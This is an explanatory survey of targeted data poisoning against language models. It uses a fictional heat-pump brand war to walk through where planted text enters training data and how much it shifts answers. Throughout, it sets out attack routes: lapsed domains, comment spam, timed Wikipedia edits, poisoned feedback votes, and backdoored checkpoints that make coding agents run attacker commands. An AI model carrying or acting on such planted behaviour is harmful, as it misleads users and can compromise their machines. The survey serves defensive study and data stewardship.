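# Targeted data poisoning against specific future inputs of language models

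## What poisoning aimed at one future message is

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what a model later does. Language models are vulnerable to it because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people their developers don't know. An attacker who targets one future message wants to change the model's answer to a particular question that someone else will write, while leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers in 2018 and have been adapting them to text since about 2020.

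Suppose two firms make competing heat pumps, the fictional Halvmark 6 and Ostrel 40. Some months from now, a customer will ask an online assistant which one to buy. Without interference, the assistant would usually recommend the Halvmark, but the Ostrel's maker wants it to recommend the Ostrel. The firm cannot alter the customer's message, the assistant's servers or the code that trains the model. It can only put text where the developer of the next model may collect it for training. The customer's question is the target message, "buy the Ostrel" is the target response, and the text the firm puts out is the poison. The poison budget is the amount of poison that gets into the training data, measured as a number of documents or a share of the whole.

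### How a model is trained, and on whose text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text split into tokens, short chunks often a few characters long, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue a text fluently and has absorbed many facts, but it makes a poor assistant. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to answer in the same way. In preference tuning, people compare several answers to one request, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score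 may come from a second model trained on people's comparisons.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes this sequence for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. A large amount of low-quality raw internet text comes first, followed by small, high-quality sets of human-written answers, comparisons and prompts.

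Developers pretrain models on outsiders' text because they need far more text than any company could write or read for itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, so developers scrape the web. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its public training notice that its crawler collects pages anyone can browse freely, and that it also buys datasets and uses openly available ones. Anthropic's summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026, which gave outsiders more than two years to publish text that the crawler could collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) found that text injected by third parties can reach pretraining data at practical scale.

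The fine-tuning sets are much smaller, but developers often do not write them in-house. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, note that academic collections of instructions invited anyone to submit tasks, and that OpenAI used prompts users had typed into its website. Contractors also supply some of the data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users among its data sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors.

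Preference tuning and reinforcement learning also depend on outsiders, who can influence the model by supplying a request or a rating without writing an answer. Anthropic's notice lists conversations that users submit as feedback as a source of training data. Even synthetic data, which Anthropic (2026) lists among the training data for its 5.5 models, comes from other models that learned from human text. These later stages deserve as much attention as the web crawl because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

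### Three aims an attacker may have

Some attackers want to damage the model in general. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and trace it to early attacks on spam filters and on programs that detect computer worms. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which changes to 3% of a training set lowered a classifier's test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences. Routine testing would reveal a loss that large, which makes this kind of attack easy to notice. Ostrel's maker would also gain nothing from an assistant that answers every question badly.

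Other attackers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, such as a phrase, called the trigger. In the classic version, the attacker supplies the trigger when the model is used. In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, a classifier trained on pictures of stop signs with digital stickers added then misread signs that carried the sticker. Such a backdoor suits an attacker who will later talk to the model or can slip the trigger into what it reads. It is useless to the heat-pump firm because no customer will type the firm's secret trigger phrase.

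The remaining aim is to change the answer to a message that someone else will write. Shafahi and colleagues motivate it with a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, so she cannot use any method that alters the input, but she can influence what the filter learns from. The heat-pump firm is in the same position. Because such an attacker does not control the input, the attack depends on guessing in advance what it will be.

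The line between a backdoor and an attack on someone else's message is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used triggers chosen by the attacker that innocent users would write anyway, such as the title of a James Bond film or "Apple iPhone". With "Halvmark" as a trigger, the customer's question would set off the planted behaviour, but so would a repair technician's question about error codes. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies a still wider attack, in which content of the attacker's choosing appears in answers to one whole type of task while the model behaves normally on others. At the narrow end, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes targeted poisoning as in effect a backdoor that only one specific image can trigger.

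Researchers label these attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues classify the trigger-phrase attack of Wan and colleagues as targeted poisoning, but others would call it a backdoor. It is safer to ignore a study's label and check who writes the input and how many inputs other than the intended one the change affects.

### What prompt injection does instead

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with data poisoning because both involve planted text, but prompt injection acts when the model is used. An application puts its own instructions, the user's message and perhaps a web page into one input, and an attacker who controls part of that input hides instructions in it. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text telling Claude to forward the user's private messages. If Ostrel's product page contained a hidden instruction and the assistant read the page while answering the customer,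 that would be prompt injection. Poisoning the documents a model looks up also acts at the time of use and leaves the model itself unchanged.

In practice, injection and poisoning differ in where they leave evidence. An injected instruction sits in the input next to the answer it spoiled, and its effect stops once the text is gone. Poison has already changed the model's parameters, and the page that carried it may have vanished from the web long before the customer writes. Good results against one don't show that a model resists the other. In a benchmark that Anthropic reports, the chance that an injection succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, but this improvement has no bearing on what either model learned from its training data.

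### A classification of attacks

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and proposed describing every attack by four choices. The poison set is the inputs the attacker targets. The poison behaviour is the change the attacker wants in the output, and the trigger function is whatever the attacker does to an input to set off that behaviour. Deployment is how the attack reaches the victim. In data poisoning the attacker alters only the training data, whereas in model poisoning the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

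Each of the first three choices can be concrete or conceptual. The poison set might be every message containing the word "Halvmark", which is concrete, or every message from somebody choosing a heating system, which is conceptual. Similarly, the behaviour could be a fixed string, such as the name "Ostrel 40", or a general warmth towards the brand, worded differently each time.

The most useful entry for the heat-pump case is what the review calls an identity trigger, after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker does not change the message at the time of use, but still expects the behaviour to appear on the chosen inputs. The attacker may, however, have altered the training data heavily.

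Fendley and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks introduce a trigger. In their overlapping counts, 39 papers deal with keeping the poisoned text or model inconspicuous, 35 with surviving defences, and 23 with surviving further fine-tuning. None of their categories is for attacks on a single message that somebody else will write. Much of the evidence about the heat-pump customer's case therefore comes from experiments with triggers, and it applies only as far as the customer's question resembles a trigger. Fendley and colleagues also note that nearly all the attacks insert or substitute text, and that poisoning by deletion has hardly been studied.

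### What counts as success

Write *m* for the target message and *r* for the target response. The success of a poisoning attempt is the difference

$$P(r \mid m,\ \text{trained with the poison}) \;-\; P(r \mid m,\ \text{trained without it}),$$

where the two training runs are otherwise alike. These are probabilities because a language model usually draws its answers at random from the ones it finds likely, and because training has chance elements of its own, such as the order of the data.

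Most studies emphasize a simpler number, the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the poisoned model gives the target response. This number can mislead on its own. Suppose the assistant recommends the Ostrel in 60% of trials after poisoning. If an unpoisoned model would have done so in 55% of trials, the difference is only five percentage points and may be noise. If the unpoisoned figure was 5%, poisoning has made a rare recommendation the usual one. The better studies also report results for unpoisoned models, so readers can distinguish these cases. Wallace and colleagues report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistakes, Wan and colleagues test a poisoned and an unpoisoned model on the same examples, and Shafahi and colleagues plot the probability that clean and poisoned models assign to the wrong class.

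The comparison takes a lot of compute because every point on such a curve requires training a model. Wallace and colleagues tried only three trigger phrases for their sentiment classifier because each phrase required dozens of training runs. Wan and colleagues found that results varied between runs, and they got a mostly steady trend for their 3-billion-parameter model only after averaging three runs. Pretraining a frontier model twice to check one answer is impractical, so direct measurements of this difference come from smaller models or from later stages of training, which need less compute.

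The meaning of a success rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average over a test set, which suits a trigger meant to work on many inputs. With a single target message, there is no set to average over. Shafahi and colleagues dealt with this by running their main experiment 1,099 times with a different target image each time, so their success rate measures how reliable the method is across targets. For text, one can also sample the model's output repeatedly, as Wallace and colleagues did when they drew 100 continuations of "Apple iPhone" and judged by hand how many were negative.

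*PoisonForge* scores an answer as a success if it contains one of the attacker's chosen terms, so an answer telling the customer to stay away from the Ostrel 40 would count as a success for Ostrel. This rule is reasonable for testing whether planted content surfaces at all, but it is a poor guide to what the customer will buy.

### Why the other answers need measuring too

A collateral effect is a change in the model's answers to messages the attacker did not target. The early studies measured it by accuracy on ordinary test data and found almost none. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2% in Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment. Wallace and colleagues saw it fall from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst, and Wan and colleagues found no effect.

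Numbers like these show that a normal benchmark score is no evidence that a particular message is safe, but they are weaker evidence that the attack was precise. A general test set contains few if any questions about heat pumps, so a model that had started recommending the Ostrel to everyone with a cold house could still score normally. Testing how far the effect spreads requires related questions, such as the same choice between two other brands, or a question about the Halvmark unrelated to buying. Fendley and colleagues argue for using several measures of clean performance instead of one, which leaves room for such questions.

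If the poison makes the model favour the Ostrel in every conversation about heating, it works more like a publicity campaign that happened to reach the training data, and many people could notice it. If it changes the answer to the targeted message but not the answers to similar ones, the customer is the only person who will ever see the effect, and has no other answer to compare it with.

### From single images to instructions

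Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network, retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, and added one altered image to the training data that a human would label correctly. The network misclassified the chosen test image in all 1,099 runs. They attribute this to the layer having 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, which made it certain to fit every example, including the poison. When they retrained all the layers of another network, they needed about 50 poison images and succeeded up to 60% of the time. Two years later, Geiping and colleagues showed that the attack doesn't require a pretrained network. They made barely visible changes to 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, and networks trained from scratch on the result misclassified an unaltered image.

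Wallace and colleagues added 50 poison examples to a sentiment dataset of 67,439, less than 0.1% of the total. None of the 50 contained the trigger phrase, the name of a James Bond film, yet the retrained model classified 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. When the poison examples did name the film, the rate was 100%. Getting a model to write something proved harder than getting it to misclassify. After training on 150 poison examples that did not name the iPhone, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations about the iPhone were negative.

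Wan and colleagues studied poisoning in instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples to teach it to carry out requests. They poisoned five of ten training tasks and tested on thirteen other tasks not used in training. With enough wrongly labelled examples, up to 400, models of 3 and 11 billion parameters classified negative texts as positive nearly every time the trigger phrase appeared. The result is relevant to an assistant that answers all sorts of questions because the effect spread to tasks that had not been poisoned. The training set held roughly 5,000 examples, so even 100 poison examples made up about 2% of it.

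Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison. Their 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as their 770-million-parameter model. Fendley and colleagues, however, cite later studies in which models of different sizes were about equally susceptible. For pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* shifted attention from the share of the data that is poisoned to the number of poisoned documents. As few as 250 were enough to plant a backdoor. The following sections cover research since these early experiments, starting with where planted text can enter the training data.

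## Finding where planted text could enter the training data

A data steward, the person responsible for what goes into a training set, can begin by listing everyone who can add text to it and where they can add it. For each entry point, the steward needs to know what the developer sees when text arrives and what record of it will remain a year later. A training example from a contractor can carry a name and a date, while a comment under a blog post may reach the model as an unmarked paragraph of the post itself.

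### Crawled web pages

Anyone who runs a website can get text into a web crawl. Ostrel's maker already has a site and can fill it with praise for the Ostrel 40, which is ordinary marketing. The developer sees the page's address, collection time and text, none of which shows why the firm wrote it. A developer who keeps the raw pages has a fairly good record, because the copies remain even if the firm later changes or deletes its site.

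Some image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the pictures. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and choose what later downloaders receive. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reported that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

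Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could insert poisoned data, then checked that the amount was enough to matter. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified their chosen target image 60% of the time. The heat-pump firm's aim is similar, but involves text instead of images.

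The team's remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets now do so. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals. Hashes help even less with Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that many developers take text from, because there is no trusted original of the web to compare it with and legitimate pages change all the time.

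Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains in this way, and found none. The closest case was a speculator's domain that returned advertisements. Since then, people have begun openly serving poison to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 involving tarpits, which feed crawlers generated text. One tool, Poison Fountain, provides a public feed of poison. These actions are good evidence that some people are willing to poison training data, but not that any of them can change a model's answer to one chosen question.

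### Public comment sections

Comment sections let people write on pages they do not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* is the fullest study of this route, and it assumes a fairly weak attacker. This attacker can use the web as any visitor can, automate the posting of comments, and run the filtering tools that some developers publish. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect and has no access to the developer's code, data or model. The attacker may want to degrade the model, or to reach its users with particular claims and recommendations, as Ostrel's maker does.

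The researchers' method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text planted in this way ends up in the finished training corpus. It splits the journey into stages and multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

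A comment is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text and removes menus and other clutter. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers used stored pages instead of posting comments online. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran a standard extraction tool, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The last stage used the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining corpus. Simple rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. Ordinary comments passed at an only slightly higher rate, 7.2%, so most of the loss had little to do with the poison.

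Multiplying the rates from the three stages gives about 0.13% of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stage figures support the lower number. The paper points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. However, an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach that total.

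A more useful figure is the number of web pages an attacker would have to try, which the paper estimates at 100,000 to 1 million. That many attempts would get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, enough to plant a backdoor according to an earlier finding. The estimate allows for inclusion rates below the one the paper measured, and the paper considers the attempts feasible with automated commenting.

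The 0.13% figure may be too high because it treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only about 23% had forms that accepted comments from people without accounts. If the attacker could use only those, the rate would fall to roughly 0.03%, which is still compatible with the authors' upper figure of a million pages. The authors add that some sites have bot protection that can't be seen in a stored page, that the big developers' crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's, and that different filters could change the result.

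HalfLife can also rule out routes, such as advertising networks. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements, because the networks insert their content only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when the researchers used a crawler that ran the code, they found no advertiser's words in the extracted text. Ostrel's maker could therefore buy space through these networks on every heating website without adding any text to the corpus.

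Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When the researchers tried this, claims that one brand is better than another, the kind of poison that would matter to the heat-pump customer, survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%.

To test the effect of poison that gets into the training data, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with planted comparisons of Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The team then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time. The figure rose to 63.7% with the smallest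 share of poison and 71.5% with the largest.

Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the planted brand was 53.6% at the smallest dose and 54.0% at the largest, against 51.3% for the clean model. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of brands, so gaps of two or three points could be noise. The smallest model kept more of the effect. Its preference was 63.9% at the largest dose, against 56.5% for the clean model of the same size.

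The study's estimate of attacker effort relies on a 250-document figure from backdoors with triggers, but its brand experiments used much more poison. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, even the smallest dose amounts to roughly ten thousand comments of 37.5 words. The study has good evidence that comments can enter a corpus, but weaker evidence that an attacker could post enough of them to change which heat pump an assistant recommends.

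Comments are also hard for a developer to spot, because extraction merges them with the article above and the filters then judge the document as a whole. If the developer has kept the raw page, it still shows which part was a comment. The paper suggests extracting comments separately, flagging pages with open forms, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added.

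### Editable reference sites

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors usually remove vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this by editing an article just before the snapshot, which keeps the malicious text even if an editor corrects the live page an hour later. From past edits and reversions, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles. For the other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

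The team made no edits to test these estimates, and expected editing limits and IP address bans to keep a real attacker well below them. However, the firm selling the Ostrel would be interested in only a handful of articles about heat pumps, far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Wikipedia publishes an unusually good record, listing every edit with its time, so a steward who finds a suspicious sentence in a snapshot can look up when it was added and whether editors later removed it. Carlini and colleagues proposed using this record before release, by holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

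Both of their attacks exploit sources that the attacker can identify in advance, and the analysis stops once the poison is in a snapshot or a download. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines ordinary pages scattered across the web, which supply far more of a modern corpus than Wikipedia does, and follows the planted text through extraction and filtering. Someone who posts comments on such pages can't be sure the text will reach the training data, whereas the buyer of a lapsed domain on a published list knows that downloaders will come.

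### Downloaded datasets and finished models

Developers who adapt a model for their own use often download the fine-tuning data, and sometimes the model, from strangers on public sites. A downloaded dataset is easier to inspect than a crawl because it is smaller and the developer has every example. But the developer may know only the uploader's account name, and the uploader may have collected the examples from other people. The download record shows when the file arrived, but not who wrote each line.

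*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published for Microsoft in November, reports that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. The danger comes from coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands for their users. Besides giving bad advice, as a poisoned chat model can, a poisoned agent can act on the machine directly.

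Three Microsoft researchers from that group also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The study planted backdoors in two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran them in three coding-agent programs. When the trigger appeared in material the agent was reading, the model issued the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of trials. The backdoored models could also beat the clean ones on ordinary coding tests, which gives people a reason to choose them. The authors say that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

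The 96.2% result may not carry over to a firm that only slips examples into another developer's dataset. The attacker in that study controls the training method as well as the data and publishes a finished model, which Fendley and colleagues classify as model poisoning. The firm has much less control. The backdoor also activates only when the input contains a trigger, which the heat-pump customer won't supply.

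A checkpoint can be compromised without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Such a model's dataset record could be complete and show no sign of tampering. Microsoft's researchers found that frontier AI agents could detect the altered parameters. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company has not seen the technique in real use.

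Trying out a downloaded model is a poor check for backdoors, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A steward's list of sources should therefore include the starting model, its publisher, and the text the developer later trained it on.

### Contractors, users and staff

Hired contributors write fine-tuning examples, so each word they write has a lot of influence on the model. A contractor whose task is to write shopping advice could praise the Ostrel outright. But the developer chooses these people and can record who wrote each example. That record is less reliable when a labelling company subcontracts the work and delivers only the finished file. There is little evidence of attacks through this route, and the researchers who raised the possibility did not test it.

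Nearly anyone with an account can submit user feedback. The developer sees the conversation, the rating and the account that sent them. It can therefore find one account that rates hundreds of answers about heat pumps, but it may not be able to connect a hundred accounts that rate a few each. Its rules for keeping users' conversations determine how long this record lasts.

Insiders can add text at every stage, including after the filters have run. They may also be able to alter the logs that would expose them, so a steward would want records that the people preparing the data cannot change without being noticed. The policy researcher Banerjee warns that someone with access to a training set can insert examples that compromise the model's outputs and leave no obvious trace in the finished model. The warning is based on how models learn rather than on a measured rate, but it agrees with the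 Microsoft findings on how little a backdoored model reveals.

### Is getting in practical?

The argument that planted text could enter the training data is that outsiders can write to much of what developers collect, at little cost, and that some attacks need very little poison, as the LAION-400M test showed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors planted in agents through pretraining data and also tested lower shares of poison. Developers who publish their sources and filters, as the makers of Dolma 3 do, also let attackers test their planted text in advance.

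Sceptics argue that most planted text never reaches the training data. In the HalfLife test, filters removed 94.5% of the comments that had survived extraction, and repeatedly rewording the planted text with an AI model's help did not significantly improve its chances of getting through. An attacker targeting a commercial assistant also doesn't know what its developer crawls or discards. People who discuss poisoning tools disagree about whether filters stop the tools' output. In the threads that *Anti-AI in the Wild* examines, 11 assert that it gets past pretraining filters and 16 expect the filters to remove it.

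The first argument is stronger on whether planted text can enter the training data. A low inclusion rate makes the attacker post more, which automation makes inexpensive, but it doesn't keep the text out. A private pipeline could as easily be looser than Dolma 3's as stricter, so secrecy doesn't clearly favour the developer. The sceptics have the stronger case on how much the attacker can control. A commenter can't choose which pages survive, and none of these studies planted text on the live web that then entered a commercial model's training data and changed its answer to one chosen question. A steward would do well to assume that some planted text will get into any large crawl, and to spend the remaining effort finding out whether it could affect the messages that matter.

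### Entry points in the heat-pump example

| Entry point | What Ostrel's maker might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Publish praise on its own site, or on a lapsed domain | Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of two image datasets for $60. *Anti-AI in the Wild* documents people serving poison to crawlers. |
| Public comment sections | Recommend the Ostrel under other people's articles | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates 0.13% inclusion from simulations. The effect on brand preference mostly faded after clean fine-tuning. |
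| Editable reference sites | Change encyclopedia articles about heat pumps | Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles were open to this, without making any edits. |
| Downloaded datasets and models | Offer a free set of home-heating questions and answers, or a ready-made assistant | Minnich and colleagues report that both can carry attacks on coding agents. Syros and colleagues reached 96.2% success, with a trigger and full control of training. |
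| Hired contributors | Get a friendly contractor to write the shopping advice | Researchers have raised the possibility but not measured it. |
| User feedback | Rate answers that recommend the Ostrel highly | Anthropic lists conversations submitted as feedback among its training sources, which confirms the route but not its effect. |
| Insiders | Persuade an employee to add or alter examples | Banerjee argues that the finished model would show no obvious trace. No experiment gives a rate. |

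## Recognising planted examples that resemble the target message

Direct poisoning puts the target message, or something close to it, into the training data together with the target response. For Ostrel's maker, this could mean pages where one person asks which of the two heat pumps to buy and another recommends the Ostrel 40. A reviewer can often recognise this kind of poison by reading it, but has to know where to look. That depends on how closely an example must resemble the customer's question to affect the answer.

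### How one example changes other answers

When a model trains on a message and an answer, that answer becomes more likely for that message. The update also changes parameters that the model uses for everything else, so its answers to other messages move too. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out by how much. For an answer one token long, a training step on message $m'$ changes the model's predictions for message $m$ by approximately

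$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid m) \approx -\eta \, A(m)\, K(m,m')\, G(m').$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. $G(m')$ is the model's current prediction for the training message minus the answer in the example. The equation's minus sign therefore moves the model towards that answer, and the update shrinks as the model learns it. $K(m,m')$ measures how similarly the model processes the two messages, and is large when parameter changes that alter the output for one also alter the output for the other. If $K$ is near zero, training on the example hardly changes the prediction for $m$. $A(m)$ depends only on the current prediction for $m$ and keeps the probabilities summing to one.

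An exact copy of the customer's question, paired with a recommendation of the Ostrel, should therefore have the largest effect, and a paraphrase of the question should have a smaller one. A page about servicing the Halvmark shares the subject, but it trains the model on an answer about servicing, so it should have little effect on the recommendation.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found a similar ordering. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented people and places. After each insertion, the probability of a key phrase rose most in a sentence copied from the passage, less in a paraphrase, and least in a sentence that combined several of the passage's statements. The gains shrank as training continued on other text. When the researchers reworded the passage each time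 they inserted it, the gap between the copied sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. A customer who happens to word the question differently from the poison is therefore not well protected.

Models often fail to use fine-tuned facts in questions that need a further step of reasoning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the trained answers but got only about 5% to 18% right when a question chained one fact to another. On questions whose answer often matched the trained one, they scored 77% to 98%. The facts were often stored in the model even when it failed to use them. When the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the subject into a better-placed layer, accuracy on the chained questions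 rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites another gap, that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". An assistant poisoned to recommend the Ostrel might still base an estimate of next winter's heating bill on the Halvmark.

A model can also apply what it learns from a text in contexts where it makes no sense. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. After learning a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model suggested that polluted water could be vermilion. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. Words spread the most when the model had initially given them a probability below about one in a thousand in their context. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce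 this pattern, but each came within about 160 training examples of the last, far more often than a web page would recur in pretraining.

The effect of poisoning seems to spread more to prompts that resemble the planted examples than to prompts that logically depend on what those examples say. A little-known brand like the Ostrel might appear in an answer about boilers but not in a calculation that depends on it. Stray mentions don't help a firm that wants to change one answer unnoticed, and a reviewer can look for them.

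A fine-tuned model can also respond to one question with an answer it learned for another. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small models on 5,000 conversations and tracked the probability of many possible replies. Rephrased versions of a trained answer became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the trained wording became dominant. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another. A planted recommendation could likewise appear in replies to questions other than the one it was paired with in training.

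### Changing answers by voting

An attacker may not need to write the false answer themselves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only send prompts to a model and vote its replies up or down. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, and upvotes that answer when it appears. If the developer then trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to other users, even though their prompts don't steer it towards that answer.

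The researchers ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They usually trained on 2,000 items of feedback, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They trained with KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes.

They tested three kinds of change, mostly by asking the model to choose between a true and a false option:

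- **Invented facts.** The model chose false statements about made-up animals 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the attacker's conversations also contained the question that users would later ask, as the similarity account would predict.
- **False financial news.** The model chose reports of events such as a sudden stock-market fall 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards.
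- **Insecure code.** After the attack, the model chose code that skipped a check on the security of a connection 53% of the time.

For the financial news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push in one direction, while ordinary votes are about other things and do little to cancel them.

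These tests showed the model the false answer. When it had to write its own answers, it still produced the insecure pattern in 60% of coding answers. But for the invented animals and the financial news, it went back to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 items of feedback, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues infer that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing what it knows.

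The heat-pump customer's case falls between these tests. A customer who names both products gives the model two options, as the multiple-choice questions did, and the assistant already recommends the Ostrel occasionally. The attack is harder when the customer asks only for "a good heat pump".

The effect also depends on the training method. Under DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. This is far smaller than 51% or 65%, although the paper calls it comparable to KTO. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same under both methods.

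Nobody has shown that this attack works on a deployed assistant. The researchers built the feedback logs themselves and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. GPT-5, a commercial model, produced the attacker's text in 43% of attempts when prompted in this way, so the first step is feasible on a stronger model, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes. They diluted the poison no further than 100 to 1, and a service with millions of votes might dilute it far more or discard most votes before training.

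### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

The task-wide attack in *PoisonForge* needs no trigger phrase, so an ordinary request, such as one for a poem, is enough to bring out the planted content.

The researchers added 10 poisoned examples of a target task to 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks. The poison made up about 1% of the examples and 1.8% of the tokens. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on this data. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions it was always the same term, and in others it could be any member of a category, such as countries in Central America. They gave each model 500 new requests for the target task and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

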